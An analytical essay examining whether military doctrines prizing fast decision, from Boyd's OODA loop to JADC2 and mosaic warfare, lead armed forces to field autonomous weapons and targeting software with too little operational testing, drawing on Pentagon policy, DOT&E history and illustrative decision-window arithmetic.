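# How military doctrines of fast decision affect the testing of autonomous weapons

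## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Many armed forces teach that the side which decides and acts faster wins. Military writers use the word "tempo" for how fast a force decides and acts compared with its opponent. The best-known account of why tempo matters is the OODA loop, the American fighter pilot John Boyd's description of conflict as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Machines now do part of this work: computers sort radar contacts into friends and threats, software proposes targets to staff officers, and some weapons can select and strike a target without a further human order. Such machines need to be tested before soldiers can sensibly rely on them, and testing can take months or years.

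Doctrines of fast decision may conflict with the testing of weapons. The claim is that armed forces which believe in fast decision field automated and autonomous weapons before anyone has shown that they work, and then leave operators to find, during the war, the faults that tests would have found.

Experts have come close to making this claim. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, was the first head of the AI centre at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he warns that rushing AI into the field "as fast as possible" would end with troops discovering in battle that it does not work as intended. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, argues that when new tools reach units within months, training shrinks and operators rehearse fewer of the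 situations they will meet. But Shanahan is worried about the fear of losing to China and Kreps about how quickly the tools arrive, and neither blames a doctrine of fast decision.

The full claim has four links:

1. Commanders and planners prize fast decision and write it into doctrine, the official teaching on how to fight.
2. People can only decide so fast, so commanders who want more speed ask for automation.
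3. The same haste leads officials to shorten the testing of the automated systems.
4. Operators, and use in war, fail to catch the faults that remain.

The claim depends on all four steps. If officials test automated weapons as thoroughly as anything else they buy, doctrine has produced fast weapons but no special danger. If officials cut the tests but trained crews reliably catch the errors, the cuts do little harm. The step from haste to shorter testing needs particular care, because "haste" can mean two things.

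### Two kinds of speed

Decisions in battle take seconds or minutes. They have to fit within the decision window, the time between noticing a possible threat and the last moment at which a response can still work. Getting equipment to troops takes months or years, and contracts, factories, safety reviews and tests slow it down.

Officials often confuse the speed of a weapon in combat with the speed of its approval. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the offices that approve counter-drone equipment to treat their own delays as operational risks, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*. A spokesman for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force added that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat." But a drone's speed has little to do with how fast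 officials approve equipment. Getting a jammer to a base a year sooner means it is there when a drone comes, which is a good reason to hurry, but it does not make the jammer react faster.

A force can want faster decisions in battle without wanting faster delivery of new systems, or the reverse. Kreps recalls the US Navy's early attempts at networked battle management, which were meant to speed up the handling of a battle. They were technically workable well before they came into wide use, but long test cycles, quarrels between the services and slow changes of doctrine kept them in limited trials for years. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the same audience as Shanahan that the Pentagon risks "getting bogged down in process" if it tests AI for personnel paperwork as it would test a weapon. Delivering that software sooner would not help anyone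 win a firefight. Arguably, a commander who depends on split-second automation should want more testing than usual, because the decision window leaves no time to correct a mistake.

Software brings the two speeds closer together. Shanahan points out that military AI becomes outdated unless its makers keep updating it, especially in wartime, when the enemy is trying to corrupt it. Updates may then come every few hours or days. Kreps writes that in Ukraine, developers updated the Delta battle-management system while units were using it in combat. Under those conditions, the opponent adapts while a test is under way. A belief in tempo could plausibly spread from combat to testing, but only evidence can show whether it does.

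### Automated, autonomous, and the loop

An automated system performs a task, such as tracking an aircraft or ranking a list of buildings, without a person doing it. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous only if it can choose what to attack. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If the weapon is also designed to let an operator step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, the Pentagon calls it operator-supervised.

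A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not enemy tanks in general. The weapon may do nearly everything else by itself, including spotting possible targets, ranking them and timing the shot. These definitions come from the Pentagon's directive of January 2023. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

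Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe human control as "in the loop" or "on the loop." A person in the loop must approve each engagement, while a person on the loop can stop the machine but does not have to approve what it does. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase appeared nowhere in the policy. The Pentagon instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment," a standard it has never precisely defined.

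Hardware alone often does not determine whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which would put that person in the loop. The same aircraft may therefore fall into either category depending on how its owner runs it. This complicates testing, because trials in which a person approved every shot show little about how the drone behaves when nobody has to approve them.

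Targeting software such as Israel's Gospel and Lavender is harder to classify. These programs recommend targets, and they fall outside the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as long as a person makes the selection. CSIS, in *Defining Autonomy*, would instead count software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Errors in a target list can get people killed, as a faulty missile can, so the claim about testing has to cover such software under either definition.

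### Testing, and why Congress created DOT&E

Asman (1983) explains in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* that engineers and technicians use developmental testing to measure whether a weapon meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, ordinary servicemen use the weapon in the field to learn how it would perform in combat and what upkeep it needs. The U.S. Code requires "realistic combat conditions" for operational tests, and the users must be typical, which rules out the maker's best technicians.

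The Javelin antitank missile shows why the difference between technical and operational tests matters. At one stage, the Army considered passing technical tests enough to show that the Javelin was fit for combat. In an operational test, soldiers carried the missile a realistic distance before firing it, and missiles then failed to leave the launch tube when the gunner pulled the trigger. The cause was a badly designed wiring harness on a restraining pin. This account comes from *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a study of 13 weapons by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

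Congress took more than a decade to get an independent check on operational tests. A 1971 law required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress, and according to the National Academies, the deputy secretary of defense then told each service to assign its operational tests to a command independent of the weapon's developers. But the official in charge of operational testing for the whole department still had a conflict of interest, because he reported to the under secretary responsible for developing the weapons. A congressional staffer quoted by Asman likened the Pentagon to students who "not only grade their own exams, but make them up as well." Reports that these conflicts had led to poor tests, and to weapons that performed badly in service, persuaded Congress to create the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in September 1983. Congress did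 so over what the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* calls the "vehement objections" of the Pentagon's leaders.

DOT&E approves the services' plans for operational tests and reports the results to the secretary of defense and to Congress before a weapon enters full-rate production. It is independent of the people who buy weapons, who, according to GAO, pursue performance, cost and schedule, while DOT&E is concerned only with testing performance. GAO found that DOT&E consistently urged more testing before full-rate production, while the services sought less and accepted more risk. DOT&E can only advise on whether to proceed, so the Pentagon can go ahead with a weapon despite a bad report.

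The office has faced opposition ever since. In 1995, members of a House-Senate conference considered repealing its charter. Senator Pryor, one of the senators behind the 1983 law, called this "dangerously shortsighted" in a speech, *Operational Test and Evaluation* (1995). The office survived, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that large staff cuts in 2025 had reduced its capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. The motto on DOT&E's website is now "Weapons That Work — Faster."

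### What "undertested" means

A weapon is undertested if an armed force fields it without evidence that the weapon and its crew work acceptably together in the conditions where the force will use them. Fielding a weapon means giving it to units for operational use. The Pentagon defines a prototype as fielded as soon as someone uses it in real operations, regardless of its official label.

The definition should include the crew because so many failures start with them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction first among the causes of failure, ahead of malfunctions and software errors. Wallin gives the example of a dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. DARPA then put the program in a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard who could switch it off. Many of the novel manoeuvres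 that had excited the developers led the pilots to switch it off.

"Acceptably" leaves room for judgment. For the Pentagon, minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon that never fires would not qualify. An "undertested" weapon is one that lacks enough evidence to show it works, though it may work perfectly well. The term also covers a weapon that a force tests thoroughly, sees fail and fields anyway. It fits that case a little awkwardly, but the evidence that the weapon works is still missing.

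### Other reasons for thin testing

Doctrine is only one possible cause, and some of the others are older and duller.

The most obvious reason to automate a weapon is that a missile or a swarm of drones may leave too little time for any person to decide. A navy would want an automatic defence against such an attack even if it had never adopted John Boyd's ideas about fast decision. Pentagon rules require three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The rules exempt operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from this approval, though the services must still test them. The speed of an attack can therefore explain why a force automates, but it does not by itself explain why anyone would test the resulting weapon less.

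Budget and schedule pressures can weaken testing. Asman complained in 1983 that the Pentagon took money from test funds to cover cost overruns elsewhere and shortened test schedules to speed up procurement. GAO found much the same attitude in 1997. Programme offices saw operational testing as something outsiders imposed on them, and pushed to reach production even when they were unsure the system would work.

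Contractors also want to reach production early, as do officials whose careers depend on a programme. Senator William Roth, a sponsor of the 1983 law, said so at a hearing that June, in a statement reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019). He saw "many benefits" in hurrying, so long as somebody independent checked what the weapon could do.

Fear of a rival can also create pressure to field weapons quickly. In 1983 Asman called for better tests but assumed that the United States had to develop weapons faster to keep up with the Soviet Union. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump cites competitors who are already deploying military AI and orders the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," while also requiring rigorous testing. This fear is different from a doctrine of fast decision,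 though the two are easy to confuse. A general can fear that the other side will get a weapon first without believing that whoever decides first wins the battle, and the same fear could start a race for stealth paint or a better tank gun.

These pressures usually occur together. GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, testimony from June 1983, said that decision-makers were giving test results too little weight, and blamed a programme's national priority, the threat, long lead times and special interests. GAO's later cases include the C-17, a transport aircraft that the Pentagon put into full-rate production although it had failed to meet its objectives for dropping a brigade by parachute. Militaries don't buy transport aircraft to react faster than an enemy, so some inadequate testing would exist without any doctrine of fast decision. The claim therefore has to be about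 the additional effect of such doctrines.

### What evidence would support the claim

The most direct evidence would be officials saying they cut tests because crews must be able to react in seconds and need the weapon now to do so. An official who skips a trial because China may field the weapon first is also citing speed, but is acting out of rivalry rather than on the doctrine.

It would also support the claim if testing shrank after a force adopted a doctrine of fast decision, and shrank most for the systems that serve the doctrine. But governments tend to change doctrine, budgets and staff at the same time, so any of these changes may have caused a fall in testing that follows a new doctrine.

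Fielding a system despite known defects shows that a force tolerates risk, but not why. When the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the M1A2 tank, DOT&E had found it unsuitable, with a turret that moved without any command and a machine gun that fired by accident. (Later design changes fixed both.) *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers a watchdog report that found a failure to follow the rules, but that failure doesn't establish a motive either. To support the claim, the record has to show that officials knew of a fault and accepted it for the sake of faster decisions.

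Comparisons would be the most telling evidence, but the hardest to get. If the doctrine shortens testing, forces should test systems more thoroughly when decisions are less urgent. A system for planning next week's supplies, for example, should get a fuller trial than one for shooting down missiles. But missile defence also has the harshest physical constraints and the most urgent need, so that contrast alone cannot show whether doctrine or necessity shortened the testing. A better comparison would be between two forces that face the same missiles, have similar budgets and enemies, and differ mainly in how much they value quick decisions.

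## How doctrines of fast decision create demand for automation

Most modern arguments for fast decision in war go back to John Boyd, but Boyd did not want computers to make the decisions. In the 1980s he complained that the Pentagon responded to failures of command by asking for more computers. The demand for automation grew later, as officers and officials turned his argument about how people think under pressure into plans for networks, and then for AI.

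### Boyd's argument

*A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a collection of Boyd's briefings, starts with fighter aircraft. Boyd wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent while turning more tightly. Its pilot could choose which fights to take and, with an attacker behind him, slow down or turn so sharply that the attacker overshot. Boyd called such sudden changes "fast transients."

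Boyd extended his reasoning about dogfights to war. He argued that a side that changes what it is doing faster than its opponent can follow will seem unpredictable. By the time the opponent acts on its picture of the situation, the situation has changed. The opponent overreacts to some things and underreacts to others, and if this goes on long enough, its forces stop working together. Boyd called this getting "inside" the opponent's OODA loop. The advantage comes from the difference in time between the two sides, which a force can widen by acting faster or by slowing the enemy down. Jamming a radar or planting a false report slows the enemy without requiring anyone on the jammer's own side to decide faster.

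Boyd's method for confusing an enemy in the air includes quick-scanning sensors, fire controls that shoot quickly and high-speed weapons, so readers who saw him as an advocate of speed had some evidence for that view.

Boyd's *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a briefing whose last known printed version dates from 1987, opens with a list of fiascos, including the evacuation of Saigon and "Desert I," the failed attempt in 1980 to rescue American hostages in Iran. He complained that officials responded by calling for more sensors, satellites, computers and displays, all tied into one giant system. Boyd thought the problem at headquarters was instead how people worked together.

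For Boyd, the most important step in the loop is orientation. By this he meant a person's images of the world, which come from heredity, culture, past experience and events as they unfold. Orientation shapes what people notice, what they decide and how they act, so he called it the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point of main effort. Speed follows from it. Officers who have been through the same varied situations come to see new ones alike. They trust one another, explain less and so act sooner. Without that common understanding, Boyd warned, "variety" and "rapidity" lead to confusion, disorder and ultimately chaos in one's own ranks. (A force with plenty of harmony and no rapidity has the opposite trouble: it becomes rigid and easy to predict.)

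One of his examples, taken from the historian Martin van Creveld, is the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish in the war of June 1967. Gavish had radio networks, written reports and air reconnaissance. He still spent most of his time at his subordinates' command posts or flying between them by helicopter, because he thought nothing could replace looking a subordinate in the eye. He also listened in on their radio traffic, and once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a brigadier's headquarters.

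*Speed versus Quickness* (2015), by Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, explains why the faster loop does not always win. Suppose B decides faster than A. A spends months persuading B to expect an attack in the wrong place, and has a way to check whether B believes it. When A attacks, B immediately rushes in the wrong direction. The Allies deceived the Germans in a similar way before D-Day. German units were often quicker on the battlefield, but Hitler held back tanks from Normandy because he expected the real landing at Calais. Spinney thinks Boyd would have called A the quicker side, since A controlled the pace.

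This is an argument for testing any machine that supplies part of a force's picture of the battlefield. Software that mistakes tractors for missile launchers would put its owner in B's position without any deception by the enemy. Boyd's last sketch of the loop, from 1995, has "hypothesis" beside decision and "test" beside action. He was describing how people and organisations learn from the world. A hurried reader could take the labels to mean that combat is the test of a weapon, but Boyd gave no reason to wait until then to start learning about it.

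### What doctrine writers took from him

In *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, Major Robert Polk found that most of the American services borrowed only the theory's four steps, as a convenient way to describe command and control, while the Marine Corps adopted much more of it.

*Warfighting*, the U.S. Marine Corps' 1997 manual of basic doctrine, calls tempo "itself a weapon—often the most important." It teaches that whoever consistently decides and acts faster gains a tremendous and often decisive advantage. Marines should not hold out for certainty, and "a good plan violently executed now" beats a perfect one next week. The manual also cautions that only speed relative to the enemy matters, that nobody can keep up a high speed for long, and that officers should not rush a decision when they have time to plan. The Corps gains speed mainly by letting junior leaders decide for themselves, guided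 by what their commander is trying to achieve, instead of asking and waiting for instructions. This is close to Boyd's own remedy, and a force could adopt it without buying computers. The Corps also warns that technology "cannot and should not attempt to eliminate humanity" from waging war.

The manual says the Marine Corps wants to use off-the-shelf technology as far as it can, partly to shorten "fielding time." It also extends its philosophy of command to peacetime work, including procuring equipment. That philosophy advises against striving for certainty before acting, so the manual applies its doctrine of tempo to procurement as well as battle. But the reason it gives is that Marines will not show initiative in war if their superiors supervise them too closely in garrison. The manual also calls for reliable equipment and for training operators before the equipment arrives. An officer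 could skip a trial in the spirit of the passage on command, but the passage does not instruct him to do so.

*Being Faster*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' manual on tactics, has a less guarded tone. It describes a good tactician as someone who feels guilty when idle and always tells himself and others, "Faster! Faster!"

Computers became central with network-centric warfare, the idea of linking sensors, commanders and weapons so that all of them work from a shared picture. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski presented it to Congress in testimony printed in *1997 Congressional Hearings*. He promised "speed of command", meaning a well-placed early blow followed by changes so rapid that the enemy loses his options before he can use them. His main example was HARM, a missile that attacks air-defence radars. In a military analysis, networking HARM with other weapons destroyed the most targets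 over a whole campaign. The gain was greatest at the start, and Cebrowski told Congress that early losses on that scale "stop wars."

Cebrowski then turned to procurement. Network-centric warfare "requires the rapid assimilation of technology," he testified, and the Navy should buy commercial products off the shelf and keep replacing them. Of the early texts, this testimony comes closest to the claim that a belief in fast battle leads to fast fielding. But Cebrowski was talking mostly about information technology. He argued that ready-made products carried less technical risk than new ones, and he still wanted the fleet to experiment with new systems and tactics.

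Cebrowski later directed the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation. In the office's booklet *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, he insisted that human behaviour mattered more than the network. According to the booklet, a well-networked force shares information better, which gives everyone a better view of the situation. Units that share this view can coordinate among themselves, which speeds up command, and together these changes make the force dramatically more effective. The office called these propositions "a working hypothesis," although the booklet described how the armed forces were already implementing them.

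Edward Smith observed in *Network-Centric Warfare* that people explaining the concept often promised to "get inside the enemy's OODA loop" and then described communications equipment. He wanted to know what the equipment contributed to warfare, and why the United States should give up other capabilities to pay for it.

### From sharing information to making decisions

Cebrowski's networks carried information to people, who then made the decisions. The Pentagon's "third offset strategy," which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched in 2014, gave machines a larger role. American planners hoped that new technology would again make up for an opponent's strengths, as nuclear weapons had in the 1950s and precision weapons from the 1970s. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, put AI and autonomy at the centre of the strategy. He argued in 2015 that people could not react in time to cyberattacks, jamming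 or missiles flying at six times the speed of sound, so learning machines would have to help. He also worried that rivals might be more willing than the United States to let machines decide. The strategy drew on the limits of human reaction time, rivalry and a belief in the value of speed, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

"Mosaic warfare" creates a need for automation in another way. DARPA proposed replacing some large, expensive ships and aircraft with many smaller units that a commander could combine differently for each task. Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Harrison Schramm developed the idea under the name "decision-centric" warfare in a 2020 report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. They wanted American commanders to decide faster and the enemy, facing a confusing variety of forces, to decide more slowly and less well. A person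 would set the task and a machine would work out which units should do it. Hundreds of units can be combined in more ways than a human staff can compare, so this kind of force needs the software even when there is no time pressure.

The Pentagon applied similar thinking to all its services in joint all-domain command and control (JADC2). The strategy, summarised publicly in 2022, was to connect sensors and weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and to use AI to help commanders "sense, make sense, and act" before an opponent could. These verbs follow Boyd's, with "sense" replacing "observe" and "make sense" replacing "orient". In *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, Price (2023) applies Boyd's ideas to all-domain operations and draws attention to one that is easily overlooked. An enemy who doubts what he sees takes longer to orient himself, so a commander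 can gain time by spreading doubt, without speeding up his own staff.

Chinese officials expect a similar change. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. Chinese military writers often call it "intelligentized" warfare, meaning warfare that uses AI throughout both weapons and command. Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's command college in Nanjing, had gone further in a 2016 article, predicting a battlefield "singularity" when the human brain could no longer keep up and people would have to hand most decisions to machines. That was one officer's forecast, not official policy. The white paper gives more space to catching up, and acknowledges that China's forces lag far behind the world's leading militaries. Fear of a rival could therefore lead China to seek the same weapons even without a doctrine of fast decision.

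In 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a "Digital Targeting Web", costing more than £1 billion and due in 2027, to connect weapons and sensors so that British forces could make and carry out targeting decisions faster. For example, a ship or satellite might spot a threat, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation might then deal with it. The delivery schedule is short, but that alone does not show that anyone will cut the testing.

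Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay for the National Defense University, writes that orientation becomes "increasingly machine-mediated" as decision times shrink. Orientation was the part of the loop that Boyd cared about most, and he located it in a person's upbringing and experience. Annett wants people to keep authority by moving between three positions: in the loop, on the loop and "near" it, where they influence the machine's framing, thresholds and intent. She also thinks legal and ethical limits work better inside the software than through "episodic external review." She does not discuss weapons trials, but an independent operational test is an episodic external review, and an official who liked her reasoning might well extend it to such tests.

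### Why the remaining human starts to look slow

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, explains the pressure to automate decisions as well. AI can cut the time for observing and orienting almost to nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An opponent who removes the person from the cycle could be faster by orders of magnitude.

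Each successful piece of automation strengthens the case for the next, because the steps people still perform take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew takes 60 seconds to observe, 60 to orient, 20 to decide and 10 to act. Deciding takes up 13% of the 150-second cycle, and nobody would think of it as the problem. If software then does the observing and orienting in one second each, the cycle falls to 32 seconds and the same 20-second decision takes up 63% of it. The officer decides as quickly as before, but his decision is now the obvious step to speed up.

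Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras of the US Army War College reach a similar conclusion from psychology. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they argue that officers who face more decisions than they can handle will find shortcuts. They may approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the machine, or change its settings without permission. The machine then makes the decisions, although the officer is still formally in the loop. Hill and Gerras think that weapons able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable, but say they take no pleasure in this.

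The argument for automation is persuasive about the strain that fast decisions put on people, but less persuasive as a reason to remove them. A commander could instead hire more reviewers, narrow what the system may propose, or accept fewer decisions an hour. Only someone who has already decided that the tempo must not fall would find these remedies unacceptable.

### Is the loop too simple, and is speed the right goal?

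The British officer Jim Storr objected that armies do not work in repeating cycles. A division might need 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out. If it had to finish one loop before starting the next, it would need at least 36 hours to respond to anything new, yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster. They watched, interpreted and acted continuously, and made decisions occasionally. Storr concluded that there was no OODA loop and that the idea of getting inside the enemy's loop was deeply flawed.

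Boyd's defenders reply that he never drew the diagram Storr was attacking, the familiar circle of four arrows. Boyd's own sketch shows feedback between the stages and paths by which orientation guides action without a separate decision. According to Chet Richards, who turned the sketch into a computer graphic for him, Boyd used the phrase "OODA loop" on its own on only five of the 319 slides he made before his final briefing, and defined it on none of them.

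This answers Storr as far as Boyd is concerned, but it doesn't help the armed forces much, because many of them taught the circle. In *Shaping and Adapting* (2015), Major Paul Tremblay of the Marine Corps complained that many if not all doctrinal publications, including *Warfighting*, showed a simplified four-stage cycle. He thought this had led to a growing emphasis on absolute speed and efficiency at the expense of relative speed and effectiveness. By his account, even the service that Polk credited with the whole theory had lost much of it. The defence also makes Boyd's theory harder to test. Anyone can time a circle with a stopwatch, but Boyd's fuller loop covers nearly everything an organisation does, and it is hard to say what evidence would show that one side had got inside the other's loop.

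A more practical objection is that faster decision-making produces more errors. Suppose 2% of a headquarters' targeting decisions are wrong. At 50 decisions a day it makes one error, and at 500 it makes ten, even if the software is just as accurate. The error rate may also rise, because reviewers have less time for each case. Hill and Gerras add that mistakes spread in systems whose parts depend closely on one another. They borrow the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents," in which small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. An officer who lowers the priority of one decision to clear a backlog may upset the timing of others he cannot see.

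Defenders of tempo can fairly argue that slow decisions also cause errors. A target list that was right this morning may be wrong by evening, and a careful order is no use to a unit the enemy has already overrun. The U.S. Marine Corps sensibly advises finding out how much time the situation allows and then using it. That advice is hard to follow unless somebody works out how much time there is.

### The time budget

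For a threat that is closing in, the arithmetic is short:

decision window = (detection range − last useful engagement range) ÷ closing speed − response time

Detection range is how far away the threat is when the defender first notices it. The last useful engagement range is the distance inside which hitting the threat no longer helps, perhaps because the wreckage would strike the ship anyway. Closing speed is how fast the distance between the threat and the defender shrinks. Response time is how long the defence takes to act after someone gives the order, for example to launch an interceptor and fly it to the target.

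A missile that appears 25 km from a warship arrives in about 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. At 850 metres per second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, it arrives in about 29 seconds. The defender has less time than this in practice, because responding takes time and the missile must be stopped before it reaches the ship.

Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 2 km away and its interceptor needs 10 seconds. The slower missile leaves a window of (25,000 − 2,000) ÷ 300 − 10, or about 67 seconds. The faster one leaves about 17 seconds. It is less than three times as fast but cuts the window to about a quarter, because the interceptor takes 10 seconds in either case.

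A crew has several things to do in that window. The times below are illustrative and do not describe any particular ship.

| Step | By a person | By a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the radar contact is real | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| Identify it as hostile | 20 seconds | 1 second |
| Choose a weapon | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| Approve the shot | 10 seconds | almost none |

People can do all four steps in 40 seconds. Against the slower missile, that leaves 27 seconds, enough to repeat the identification if something looks odd. The faster missile allows only 17 seconds, so they would be 23 seconds too late. Few people would object to a computer doing the first and third steps, but that only brings the total down to 32 seconds. To meet the 17-second limit, the computer has to do the identification as well. The total is then 13 seconds, including 10 for the officer in charge to approve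 a shot at something that only the computer has identified.

A second missile uses up the little time left. Two separate approvals bring the total to at least 23 seconds. The officer can instead approve both shots together, or let the system fire unless he stops it. The second option moves him from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Warships have carried close-in guns with a fully automatic mode for decades, for much the same reason.

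The order in which people hand these steps to computers matters for testing. Computers take over the routine work early, and that work is fairly easy to check. They take over target identification next, where mistakes can kill the wrong people.

### Deadlines that physics sets and deadlines that people set

No commander chose the 17 seconds. Physics explains much of the demand for automatic missile defence, whatever a navy thinks of Boyd.

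Even here, a navy has some control over the length of the window, although it can't control the missile's speed. The 25 km limit comes from the curve of the earth. Under normal conditions, a radar's horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in metres. A radar 16 metres above the sea can therefore detect a missile flying at 4 metres from about 25 km. For a radar in an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the horizon is about 234 km. If that radar detects the missile at its horizon, the navy has more than four minutes to respond, even to the faster missile. Whether a radar aircraft is overhead depends on money and planning.

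Years before a battle, a navy usually knows roughly how fast enemy missiles fly, and it can use that time to test whether its automatic defence system misidentifies airliners as attackers.

Ground targets are often different. A building will usually be in the same place tomorrow, and if a headquarters gives its officers seconds to judge whether to bomb it, the headquarters has set that limit. The arithmetic changes too:

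time per target = (number of reviewers × working time) ÷ number of targets

Closing speed has dropped out. Everything on the right-hand side is something a commander can change.

Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender, software that proposed people in Gaza as targets. At one stage of the process, he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and felt that he added nothing except "a stamp of approval." Even 60 targets a day would take only 20 minutes at that rate, and an eight-hour shift would allow eight minutes for each. He may well have had other duties, colleagues may have checked the targets at other stages, and some of the people on the list will have been on the move. Still, his figures fit better with superiors who wanted many targets quickly and an officer who saw little point in looking longer than with a lack of time. Another user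 described an endless list, with 36,000 more targets waiting. Such a backlog feels urgent, even though software produced it and commanders decided how fast to work through it.

Hill and Gerras take their title from an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they start eating the chocolates and stuffing them into their clothes. The supervisor returns, sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through, and orders the belt to go faster. Hill and Gerras use the scene to show how people behave under strain. It also shows that the supervisor controls the belt's speed and, by checking only the output, can mistake a failure for a success.

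Many deadlines fall between the missile case and the building case. An enemy rocket launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, so the enemy limits the time available to strike it, though a commander can sometimes decline the shot and wait for another. Deadlines in network defence have recently moved closer to the missile case. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of how long attackers take, on average, to start exploiting a software flaw after its disclosure. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. Defenders did not choose that pace, and a patch that waits a week for human review may come too late.

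A single weapon can also face both kinds of deadline. A crew may need automatic fire against incoming rockets but have an hour to study a stationary truck later that day. If the crew leaves the system in automatic mode because switching is inconvenient, the need to stop rockets ends up justifying a rushed decision about the truck. Doctrine can encourage this by treating speed as good in itself. The owners of targeting software such as Maven can also encourage it if they judge the software by the number of targets it handles.

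People can change a deadline they have set themselves. The article in The Cipher Brief, which firmly supports machine speed for some tasks, suggests slowing a system down or narrowing its job until a person can properly review what it does. Otherwise, it argues, commanders should admit that the machine is deciding and design the controls to match. It also says that the evidence needed to trust most of the autonomous systems that forces are fielding or considering does not yet exist, and that gathering it "cannot be skipped because the adversary is moving fast."

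## What it takes to show that an autonomous weapon works

Gathering that evidence takes several kinds of test, because each misses faults that another would find. A drone might fly along a stretch of road, looking for enemy tanks and attacking them without human approval. Before relying on it, a commander would want to know how often it overlooks a tank and how often it attacks something else, such as a tractor or a friendly vehicle. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes testing as part of an engineering process that should produce weapons with "sufficient confidence" for use in complex environments. The amount of testing this takes can partly be calculated.

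### The stages of a test programme

Testers first need a written description of the drone's task, including where it will fly, in what weather and light, what it may attack, what else will be on the road and how long it may search. Writing this down brings out disagreements that would otherwise surface in battle. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt them one by one. Until someone decides, a tester who watches a drone destroy a lone tank cannot say whether it passed. The written description is not evidence that the drone works, and it covers only the situations that someone thought of.

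Engineers then test the parts. They heat and shake the camera, send the guidance software every kind of message it might receive, and show the image-recognition program thousands of pictures whose contents they already know. These tests are cheap, and the cause of a failure is usually easy to find, but they reveal little about how the parts behave together. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), both former directors of DOT&E, imagine a mission that fails because "drone X can't connect through network Y under condition Z." The drone and the network could each have passed all their own tests.

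Simulation tests the parts together in software. Testers can run the drone's program on thousands of virtual roads overnight, including scenes that would be unethical to stage on a test range, such as a school bus between two tanks. The results predict the drone's real performance only to the extent that the virtual roads resemble real ones.

In live trials, soldiers like those who will use the drone launch it over a range with real vehicles on it. The range needs clutter such as tractors, burnt-out hulks, smoke and friendly armour, because finding a tank in an empty field doesn't test whether the drone can distinguish it from other things. The soldiers should have only the training that ordinary units will get. *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024), from the University of Maryland research laboratory ARLIS, describes a 2021 workshop on operational testing of AI where participants called neglect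 of the human side the greatest challenge in developing autonomous systems. A live trial can show whether a tired crew understands what the drone is doing and can stop it in time. It cannot fully reproduce war, since the crew expects a target to appear and knows that nobody is shooting back.

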